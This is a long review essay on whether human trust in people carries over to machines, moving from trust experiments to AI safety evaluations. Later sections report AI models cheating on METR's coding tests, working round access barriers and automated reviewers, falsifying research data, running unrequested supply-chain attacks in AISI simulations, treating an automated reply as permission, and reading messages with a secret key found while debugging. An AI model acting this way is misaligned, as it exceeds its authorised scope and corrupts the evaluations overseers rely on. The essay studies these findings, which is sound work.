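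For harm avoidance, experiments on sycophancy come closest to such a test. The chatbots actually gave more one-sided advice, and people trusted them more. Users could not have detected the problem from the conversation alone, because a supportive answer looks the same whether or not the user deserves support. A stricter test would give people an assistant that sometimes takes a secret commission, let them use it for a few weeks, and measure whether those who were losing money trusted it any less.

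## Experiments that compare trust in machines with trust in people

Experiments that involve only machines cannot show whether people who lose trust in a failing machine would react the same way to a failing person. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people work with a robot to move boxes out of a simulated house. Participants whose robot began to fail trusted it less, liked it less and became less trustworthy partners themselves. But no participant worked with a failing human, so they may dislike any clumsy teammate.

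### The same act under two labels

The remedy is to show two groups the same advice or the same mistake, and tell one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from a machine. As in the experiments on machines alone, random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in trust to the label. Let P₁ and P₂ be the average trust in the person before and after an error, and M₁ and M₂ the average trust in the machine. The difference in starting trust is

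P₁ − M₁,

and the extra trust that the machine loses through the error is

(M₁ − M₂) − (P₁ − P₂).

Researchers need to measure trust both before and after an error. If people trust a machine more than a person at first but lose more trust in the machine afterward, they can end up trusting both equally, and a single rating taken after the error would show no difference.

Participants also infer more from a label than whether the trustee is a person or a machine. They may take "a person" to mean an expert or a student, and "an automated system" to mean a spreadsheet or a chatbot. The results therefore apply to the particular pair of labels the researchers chose.

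*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a report for the US Air Force, describes two theories that predict different results. The *computers as social actors* theory holds that people apply their social habits to machines without thinking. In the experiments behind it, participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they said afterwards that computers have no feelings. The *unique-agent hypothesis* holds that people have separate expectations of machines and judge them by those expectations.

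### Expectations before the first error

*Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007), a review of earlier research, contains the best-known list of differences. According to *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Langer, König and colleagues, 2022), the argument is that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect at its job because somebody built it for that job, but expect other people to make mistakes. They also think people adapt and machines don't. If so, they will trust a machine more than a person at first, but lose more of that trust after an error. Later researchers call this belief in near-perfect machines the *perfect automation schema*.

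*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) also bears on harm avoidance. The review contrasts trust between people, which depends on integrity, ability and benevolence, with trust in technology, which has no intentions of its own. Hopko and Mehta add that users may assume a safety system exists to help them, and so mainly judge its capability. That assumption is more reasonable for a cockpit alarm than for an assistant whose developer earns commission.

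Experiments on questions with a right answer partly confirm that people initially trust machines more than other people. In 2016 de Visser and co-authors gave people advice about number patterns from a computer, a human-like avatar or a human. Alarcon reports that people at first trusted the computer most and followed its advice more often. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, likewise argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. But they list earlier studies in which people preferred humans, mostly on matters of taste. People relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and people who imagined being patients were more likely to accept an operation if a doctor recommended it than if a computer did.

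Risk and workload also seem to affect trust. Pearson (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a person and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. Trust in the person rose as the perceived risk increased, and trust in the tool fell as the workload increased. The fall in trust in the tool is a problem for designers, because busy operators have the most to gain from automation.

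When a task involves judging or managing people, participants tend to trust machines less than humans at first. Langer and colleagues asked participants to imagine hiring trainees for an insurance company, with a shortlist from either a colleague or an automated system. Participants initially trusted the system less. They rated its ability lower than the colleague's and its integrity higher, and saw no difference in benevolence. Averaging the three ratings hid these differences and produced practically equal overall trustworthiness scores.

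These ratings conflict with a common explanation of why workers dislike AI managers. An article in the HKUST Business Review describes studies in which workers trusted AI managers much less than human managers who made the same decisions. It argues that AI has the advantage in ability and integrity but cannot seem benevolent, because workers know that it feels nothing. Participants in the study by Langer and colleagues, however, doubted the system's ability, not its benevolence. The difference in roles may explain this. A manager has power over workers, so they have reason to care whether the manager is kind, while a shortlist only has to be useful to the person who requested it.

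### After an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond after seeing a machine make mistakes. Their five studies included 2,367 people. In the first, participants and a statistical model used the application details of former business students to predict how successful each student had been. Some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own, and earned a dollar for each of ten new forecasts that came close enough to the truth.

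The model predicted better than the human in all five studies. Its predictions of the students' success correlated with the outcomes at .53, compared with .16 for the participants' predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance (p = .11). Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*. Every group would have earned more by choosing the model.

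These studies differ from the two-label design in two ways. First, the human and the model made different forecasts, and the human's errors were larger. Second, in four of the five studies, the human forecaster was the participant. People may forgive their own errors more easily than anyone else's, which would look like prejudice against machines.

The fifth study, in which the rival was another participant, helps to separate these explanations. Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence in the model was 0.55 points lower among people who had seen only its results than among people who had seen none. Confidence in oneself was 0.23 points lower among people who had seen only their own results. In the fifth study, the equivalent drops were 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the other participant. By the formula above, the model's extra loss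 shrinks from 0.32 to 0.12 points, so much of the difference in the first study may reflect leniency towards oneself. Some of the aversion remains, however, since people lost slightly less confidence in the other participant than in the model, even though the participant had made worse mistakes.

De Visser and co-authors found the same asymmetry with advice. When the advice became less reliable, trust in the computer fell faster than trust in the avatar or the human. Because the advice really had become worse, the people who kept trusting the avatar were responding less to the evidence. A designer who gives a machine a human-like appearance can therefore lead people to keep trusting it after it has become unreliable.

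Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that operators lost trust in automation when it failed on tasks they could easily do themselves. This reaction is sensible when judging people, because an accountant who cannot add will probably struggle with a tax return. It is less reliable for machines, because tasks that are easy for people may be hard for machines, and vice versa. A machine's failure on an easy task can therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform on the harder tasks people want help with.

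All of these experiments predate the spread of language-model chatbots in late 2022, and the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies was a fixed formula. People are right to expect a fixed formula to keep making the same kind of mistake, but they have less reason to expect this of a system whose answers vary from one occasion to the next and whose developer keeps updating it.

Later research has also found that trust falls after an error, but it has not repeated the rest of the pattern. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tried to resolve contradictory findings with a simulated medical X-ray task, telling participants that their support came from an AI, an expert or a novice. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, describes trust that falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way for AI and for humans,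 but is always lower for AI than for human experts. If that holds generally, people no longer trust machines more at the start or lose more trust in them after an error. Trust in AI may be lower partly because the comparison is with an expert, whereas the human in Dietvorst and colleagues' last study was just another participant.

### Failures of ability and failures of character

An inaccurate forecast is a failure of ability. A *trust violation*, meaning an event that disappoints the trustor, can also come from a lack of integrity or goodwill. To compare these, Alarcon and his team used a lending game. Participants lent money to a partner, either a person or a human-like robot, who ran through a virtual maze collecting valuable boxes and then paid them back. The partner's moves were in fact automated in both cases. In the third and fourth rounds the partner returned only half of the loan,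 for one of three reasons:

- In the ability version, the partner ran into buildings and searched places with no boxes.
- In the integrity version, the partner collected as many boxes as before but broke a promise and kept most of the money.
- In the benevolence version, the partner mainly collected red boxes, whose earnings only the partner could keep.

Participants lost the same share of their loan each time, so any difference between the versions should come from the apparent reason for the loss.

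The results depended on where people played. In the laboratory, the robot lost more perceived trustworthiness than the person after running badly and after collecting the red boxes. Online, the person lost more overall. Neither setting showed a difference between person and robot after the broken promise. Because the online result suggests the opposite, Alarcon's conclusion that people are biased against robots applies at most to the laboratory study.

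The agreement about broken promises is also weaker than it looks, because participants could not see how much the partner had earned and could only guess that it was cheating. Alarcon suggests that they had too little information to apply different expectations to robots and people. In an earlier version with human partners only, bad running damaged trust more than dishonesty did, possibly because participants could watch a runner hit a wall but had to infer a broken promise from a disappointing payment.

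Langer and colleagues studied a violation closer to real uses of AI. Their 121 participants judged twelve shortlists, and shortlists five to eight consisted mostly of men, although diversity was one of the company's stated goals. The human colleague lost more trust than the system, although they had expected the opposite from earlier research on automation.

Trust in the system may have fallen less because people see a biased colleague as choosing to discriminate and don't think software actively does so, an explanation Langer and colleagues had considered beforehand. Someone who believes, as Ryan does, that machines lack motives would see no bad motive behind the shortlist and so have less reason to be angry. A floor effect explains the result less well. Trust in the system did start lower and had less room to fall, but participants' ratings of its integrity started higher than the colleague's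 and still fell less.

That leniency makes sense if people are judging blame, but not if they are predicting harm. Women left off the shortlist are equally badly off whether a person or software rejected them, and a company that uses the same software for every vacancy will repeat the bias every time. Langer and colleagues' sample was narrow because 93 percent of participants were psychology students. The researchers also excluded 90 of the 211 people they recruited, 30 of them for misremembering whether their adviser was human. The main results held when the researchers included most of the 90.

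The studies disagree about who loses more trust, as the table shows.

| Study | What went wrong | Who lost more trust |
|---|---|---|
| De Visser and co-authors, as Alarcon reports them | Advice on number patterns became unreliable | The computer |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, last study | Inaccurate forecasts | The model, slightly |
| Rieger and colleagues | Wrong recommendations | Neither |
| Alarcon, in the laboratory | Bad running or selfish collecting | The robot |
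| Alarcon, in the laboratory and online | A broken promise | Neither |
| Langer and colleagues | Shortlists biased towards men | The human colleague |

The table only partly supports a rule that machines lose more trust for incompetence and people lose more for injustice. Older experiments support the first half reasonably well, but newer ones support it less. The second half rests on a single experiment, and the red boxes are evidence against it because people in the laboratory judged a selfish robot more harshly than a selfish person.

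### Apologies and denials

Between people, the best way to repair trust depends on what went wrong. Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that an apology worked better after a failure of ability, and a denial worked better after a failure of integrity. The usual explanation is that capable people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little to make them seem incompetent, while admitting a single lie suggests a dishonest character.

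To find out whether this applies to machines, researchers would have to combine each kind of failure with each kind of response, for both a person and a machine. Neither of the experiments on violations did this. Alarcon's runner failed in different ways but gave no explanation. Langer and colleagues used one kind of failure and one response, a message before the ninth shortlist with an apology and a statement that the problem had been solved.

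Their message restored trust in both advisers, and raised it more for the human colleague. They had predicted this, reasoning that people can learn from a mistake and software needs an update. But the colleague had also lost more trust, so there was more to regain. The wording also makes the result harder to interpret, because the message said that "we" had been made aware of the problem. Participants who thought the system was at fault could have taken this as an apology from its makers, and trusted the next shortlist because somebody had repaired the software.

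This difference may make an apology from a machine less effective. A colleague's regret is evidence that the colleague will try harder, but a program can apologize whether or not anything about it has changed. Users would therefore need evidence that the program has been repaired, such as a test on new applicants.

### Machines as moral advisers

Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, apparently because they think machines have no inner experience (cited in Myers and Everett, 2025, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*). People therefore object partly to what the machine is, and better decisions alone might not remove that objection.

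Myers and Everett studied advice, which leaves the decision to a person. Their four studies had 2,604 participants in total. The first, with 1,008 people in the UK, used stories in which somebody could save several lives by sacrificing one. In one story, people hiding from soldiers can silence a crying baby only by smothering it. In another, somebody can divert poisonous gas in a ventilation system from a room with several patients to a room with one person. An adviser, described as either a human expert or an AI, recommended or rejected the sacrifice. The adviser gave the same reasons under both labels.

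Participants trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice (p < .001 for all three). The difference in trust remained when Myers and Everett controlled for how much participants agreed with the advice.

Participants also suspected that good advice from the AI was a fluke. The more they agreed with the human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser next time, but this did not happen with the AI. People who use a friend's past advice to predict the next piece assume that the same stable values produced both. These participants seem not to have assumed this about the AI, which fits the idea that predictions about new situations are normally based on goodwill.

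The advice itself affected trust in human and AI advisers in much the same way. *Utilitarian* advice aims at the best total outcome, even if that means harming someone. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in stories like the one about the baby, where the victim's death is the means of saving the others. They trusted utilitarian advisers more in stories like the one about the gas, where the death is a side effect, mainly because most participants agreed with the advice. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants put more trust in advisers who refused to sacrifice anyone, in both kinds of story. Labelling the adviser "AI" did not significantly change this preference, though the most relevant test was close enough to significance to leave some doubt (p = .059).

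Earlier research, including a study in 22 countries, had found the same preference for people who refuse such sacrifices. One explanation is that people who will not harm others even for a good cause seem to be safer partners. If participants applied this reasoning to an AI, they were using its advice as evidence of harm avoidance. The advice is weak evidence, because a program can state a rule against killing without any disposition to follow it. The inference also leaves out the people whom the refusal allows to die.

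People can trust a machine less and still be influenced by it just as much. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment by Krügel and co-authors, in which participants read advice that ChatGPT had written about a moral dilemma. Some were told that it came from ChatGPT, while others believed that it came from a human adviser. The advice had an equal effect on what the two groups considered acceptable. This fits the gap Everett and colleagues describe between what people say and what they do. A "written by AI" warning may therefore lower the ratings people give without protecting them from bad advice.

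### Which patterns carry over

In *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, Valori, Fan and colleagues (2024) showed 152 people from 33 nationalities comics in which one character says "I am sad", the other touches the first one's arm, and the first returns the touch. The characters were either two women or a woman and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Participants rated one of the characters on ability, benevolence and integrity. Their ratings did not fit the pattern of high ability and low goodwill that would be expected if people simply saw machines as capable but uncaring.

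Participants considered the robot less trustworthy than the human, and the largest gap was in ability. The robot was rated lowest when it claimed to be sad. Participants who were generally inclined to trust technology saw a smaller gap, while those inclined to trust people gave higher ratings only to the human characters.

Ability here meant skill at comforting someone, which may require caring, or at least seeming to care. The gap in ability could therefore really be a gap in goodwill. This is also a problem for the theory of two qualities, which assumes that people can judge ability separately. That is easy enough with a bill-paying assistant, but kindness is part of the job for a companion or a nurse. The participants judged drawings of a single robot, and most had hardly any experience with real ones, so the study shows what people expect of such a machine, not how they would feel in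 its company.

Together with the hiring experiment, this means that whether people rate machines above or below humans on a given quality depends on the task. People initially rate machines higher on number patterns and lower on comforting, and a shortlisting program can seem less able than a colleague but more impartial. The broad process in the 1995 model applies to machines more consistently: people form expectations, lower them after a disappointment and raise them again when things improve. People also prefer advisers that refuse to sacrifice someone, whether the adviser is a human or a machine. The amount of trust lost after a failure does not carry over from humans to machines in any regular way, and neither does the habit of taking one piece of good advice as a sign that the next will be good too.

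Trust ratings differ more between machines and people than behaviour does. In Langer and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 73 percent of the colleague's selections and 69 percent of the system's before the shortlists became biased. While the shortlists were biased, they accepted 27 percent of the colleague's selections and 28 percent of the system's, even though they had lost more trust in the colleague. In Alarcon's laboratory study, participants took the same risks with the robot as with the person. Alarcon also describes work by Xie and co-authors, whose participants reported more trust in a supposedly human partner than in a supposed robot on drone missions, but treated the two no differently.

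Algorithm aversion is the main exception, and the form of the choice may explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between a human and a model, so even a slight preference determined which one their whole bonus depended on. In the studies where behaviour hardly differed, people mostly had one partner at a time and could only accept or reject its offer. A manager deciding whether to replace a clerk with software faces the first kind of choice, and may reject the software after seeing it make one mistake, even if it is better than the clerk. Someone who has only a chatbot to ask for advice may follow it despite distrusting it.

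## Tests of AI systems: whether ability and harm avoidance go together

A manager who rejects good software after one mistake may be wrong about it, and so may a user who follows a chatbot she distrusts. Trust ratings record opinions, so they cannot show whether either person is right. Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems by giving them tasks and counting how often they succeed and how often they do damage. The results bear on whether people are right to assume that a machine that does one task well will do similar tasks well, and that an intelligent machine will also behave well.

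### How developers divide the two qualities

AI developers use a similar division. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, words they chose partly because they are easy to remember. Helpfulness includes both ability and willingness, since the assistant should clearly attempt the task and do it efficiently. The definition excludes harmful tasks, so harm avoidance already limits helpfulness. Askell and colleagues also expected conflicts between helping the user and avoiding harm to others. Theories about one trustor and one trustee tend to leave out this harm to third parties.

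Training a model to be helpful does not by itself make it harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how paid workers talked to a language model and saw two possible answers at each step. Some workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. Others tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. The developers turned the workers' choices into a score and trained the model to raise it. Models trained to be both helpful and harmless were still very helpful, and they were far harder to provoke than models trained only to be helpful.

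Developers now often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026, covers how dangerous the model's skills are, how often it misbehaves without being asked to, and how easily people can trick it into causing harm. OpenAI also trained Astra on examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its written principles for its models.

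In this document, ability is partly a hazard because Astra is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports that Astra also handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. The second measure is needed because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

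### Ability in the next task

People who see someone answer a college physics question reasonably expect that person to manage school arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested how well this kind of inference works with language models. They showed people a question and asked how likely a model was to answer it correctly. Then they showed how a model had answered a different question and let people revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 standard AI tests.

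For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A statistical model of the survey responses put the average chance of a revision at .46 after a wrong answer and .32 after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used that statistical model to predict what people would expect of eight real language models, and compared the predictions with the models' answers. Their score for each question was

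yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A user who cares about errors to this degree should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, and with α = 99 it is 99 percent.

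At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score, .569. At the 99 percent threshold it had the worst, .379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, .392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only about one percentage point and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that people misjudged all eight models. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and a score near .38 means that people would have given it roughly a 60 percent chance of getting those questions right.

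The errors were hard to foresee because they did not follow a human pattern. One model, Llama-2 70B, worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues also show that a model can be at least as good on every question and still serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, and it is always right. Users of the stronger model conclude that it can do mathematics in general. If they ask it for all three equally often, it is wrong a third of the time.

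All eight models are now old. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had caught earlier models making mistakes. Fewer errors help users, but users may be no better at predicting the ones that remain.

### Scores for safety and scores for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models that score higher on ability also score higher on safety. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the results on a common scale, and combined them into one capability score,

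c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a model's result on one test and the weights w are those that spread the models out the most. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive number means that more capable models were safer by that test.

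| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | .81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | .33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks for obtaining harmful help | −.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based adventure games | −.50 |
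| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −.88 |

With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about .39 could easily be chance, so the results for discrimination and for these jailbreaks don't show a trend either way, but the others do. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. They warn against relying on this distinction without checking it for each new test. It does match the distinction between moral competence and moral motivation, two traits that participants in Myers and Everett's experiments expected to rise together.

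The correlation of −.67 implies that a model two standard deviations above average in ability is about 1.3 standard deviations below average in avoiding flattery. This treats a correlation between rankings as an ordinary one, which is good enough for an illustration. A user who assumes a correlation of .5 would expect the same model to be one standard deviation above average in avoiding flattery. That user would also underestimate its moral knowledge.

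Ren and colleagues worry most that developers will present gains in ability as gains in safety, which they call *safetywashing*. A larger model will score higher on ETHICS and TruthfulQA even if its developer has done nothing about safety. About half of the safety tests they examined could be used for safetywashing.

These correlations reflect how developers trained models up to 2024 and could change as training changes. Resistance to trickery seems to have changed with training. The security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read. It estimated that an attacker with up to 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent of the time against Astra. Astra is the more capable model, but OpenAI had also trained it specifically against such attacks.

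### When cheating counts as ability

Poor conduct can also distort the measurement of ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its *50 percent time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

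METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The estimate of the model's ability depended on how METR counted these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, as it usually does, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

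For a user, counting cheating as failure usually makes sense. If a programmer passes a client's checks by looking up the expected answers, the client still doesn't have a working program. But a failure normally suggests that the model lacks the skill, and a model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly. The test result doesn't show whether it could. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have mistaken a lack of integrity for competence, and estimated the model's ability at more than 20 times the figure from METR's usual method.

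Different evaluators have found this problem in different models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

METR was somewhat reassured because the cheating was easy to see. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

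### Two models and opposite rankings

Astra, released ten weeks later, had far fewer visible faults in most tests. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, showing the share of test runs in which each model did what the first column describes, so lower is better.

| Conduct | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
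| Works round a barrier such as an "access denied" message | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a decoy system outside its assigned task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes an unrequested attack on outside software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The more capable model behaves better in the first five rows and much worse in the last. OpenAI designed most of its tests to provoke bad conduct and ran them without its products' safeguards, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and the comparison between the models is more informative.

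The last row comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which reports an AISI study from September 2026. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The models could go beyond their task by mounting a *supply chain attack*, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people build on. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, while an older model, GPT-5.5, never did.

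A completed attack requires skill as well as the willingness to attack. The rate is

h = t × s,

where t is the share of runs in which the model tries and s is the share of those attempts that succeed. If both models had tried in 30 percent of runs, success rates of 97 percent for Astra and 21 percent for Sol would produce almost exactly these figures. The models would then be equally willing to cause harm and differ only in ability. That is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate.

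The two models differ in skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI asked models to take control of a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Because the attack was the assigned task, success is evidence of ability but not of bad conduct. However, a model with this skill can do more damage if it attacks something it shouldn't.

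Astra showed some caution in the unrequested attacks. It often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In those cases, Astra followed the procedure of asking for permission but missed its purpose, which is to let a person decide.

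The instructions also made a large difference. In the first round of this work, which OpenAI includes in its system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A judgment of whether Astra is harmless would therefore depend heavily on one line of the instructions.

New versions also do not always stay within their authorised scope better than earlier ones. OpenAI had described Astra as better at this than its predecessor, but within weeks it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September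 2026. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI told reporters that it had added stricter safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity help. Those safeguards limit what users can get the model to do, which is different from changing what it tends to do by itself.

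### Whether one bad act reveals a character

When a person tells one serious lie, others often conclude that the person is dishonest in general. There is some evidence of similar connections inside language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to general misconduct *emergent misalignment*. It did not happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a lesson, so the effect of the same code depended on whether writing it amounted to deceiving someone.

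Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since the model behaves much worse on some questions than on others. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, before the narrow training and could use them to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. The training also shifted the activations in similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions. These findings are roughly what one would expect if the training altered a general disposition whose effects depend on the situation.

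These experiments show what happens to a model after training on many bad examples. They do not show that a model which misbehaves once is bad in general, because a single bad act can also come from a narrow fault or a misleading instruction. Suppose that 1 percent of models have a generally bad disposition and misbehave in 20 percent of tests, while the rest misbehave in 1 percent because of isolated faults. After one bad act, the chance that a model has the bad disposition is

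(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 17 percent.

After bad acts in two unrelated tests, it rises to about 80 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why evaluators should test a model on very different tasks after it misbehaves. Repeating the same test would mostly confirm the fault they already know about.

Good conduct is no better as a guide to character. Astra never attacked a system outside its task in OpenAI's decoy test, but it did so repeatedly in AISI's simulation. OpenAI built the decoy test after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face. It did not train Astra on such decoys, though the training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra's restraint carried over to the decoys but not to the somewhat different temptation in AISI's simulation.

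### How many clean trials it takes

Evaluators can measure ability with far fewer trials than harm avoidance. Suppose that a household tests its bill-paying assistant 300 times on copies of old bills, and that the assistant completes the task in 90 percent of the trials. The standard error of this rate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.017,

and the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, or 3.4 percentage points. The household can be fairly sure that the true success rate is between 87 and 93 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes.

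Suppose also that the assistant did no harm in any of the 300 trials. If its true harm rate is h, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving for it gives

h ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the harm rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

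Whether that matters depends on the size of the harm. Say that a success, which is 90 percent likely, saves the household about $106, and that a harmful act costs it $100,000 because the assistant empties the savings account. Each use then gains about $95 on average from successes and loses $100,000 × h from harm. The two are equal when

h = 95 / 100,000 = 0.095 percent.

A harm rate of 1 percent would cost the household an average of $1,000 per use, more than ten times what it gains. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.095 percent, the household would need about 3,150 trials without harm. If the assistant did harm once, the household would need about 5,000 trials in total, with no further harm.

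Companies can run tests on this scale. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and used another model to flag misconduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking permission. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags, a rate of 0.135 percent, and Astra received 34, or 0.063 percent. If every flagged act cost $100,000 and the other figures stayed the same, using Sol would lose $40 per task on average and using Astra would gain $32. Most of these acts would cost far less, but a difference this small can still decide whether a model is worth using, and nobody could notice it from a few weeks of use.

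The flags were for conduct in coding, but a household would care more about money. In OpenAI's simulated office work, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests, even after it had received a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Those tests deliberately included ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar accounts, so the rate for ordinary bills should be much lower, though only a test on ordinary bills could show by how much.

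The household may also be unable to wait for 3,150 trial payments. It would not need that many before giving a human bookkeeper the chequebook, because it could use other evidence, such as the bookkeeper's fear of prison or affection for the family. With a machine that gives no such evidence, limiting transfers protects the household more than further testing does. A cap of $1,000 reduces the possible loss by a factor of 100 and raises the break-even harm rate to 9.5 percent, so about 32 clean trials are enough.

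### Tests that a model recognises

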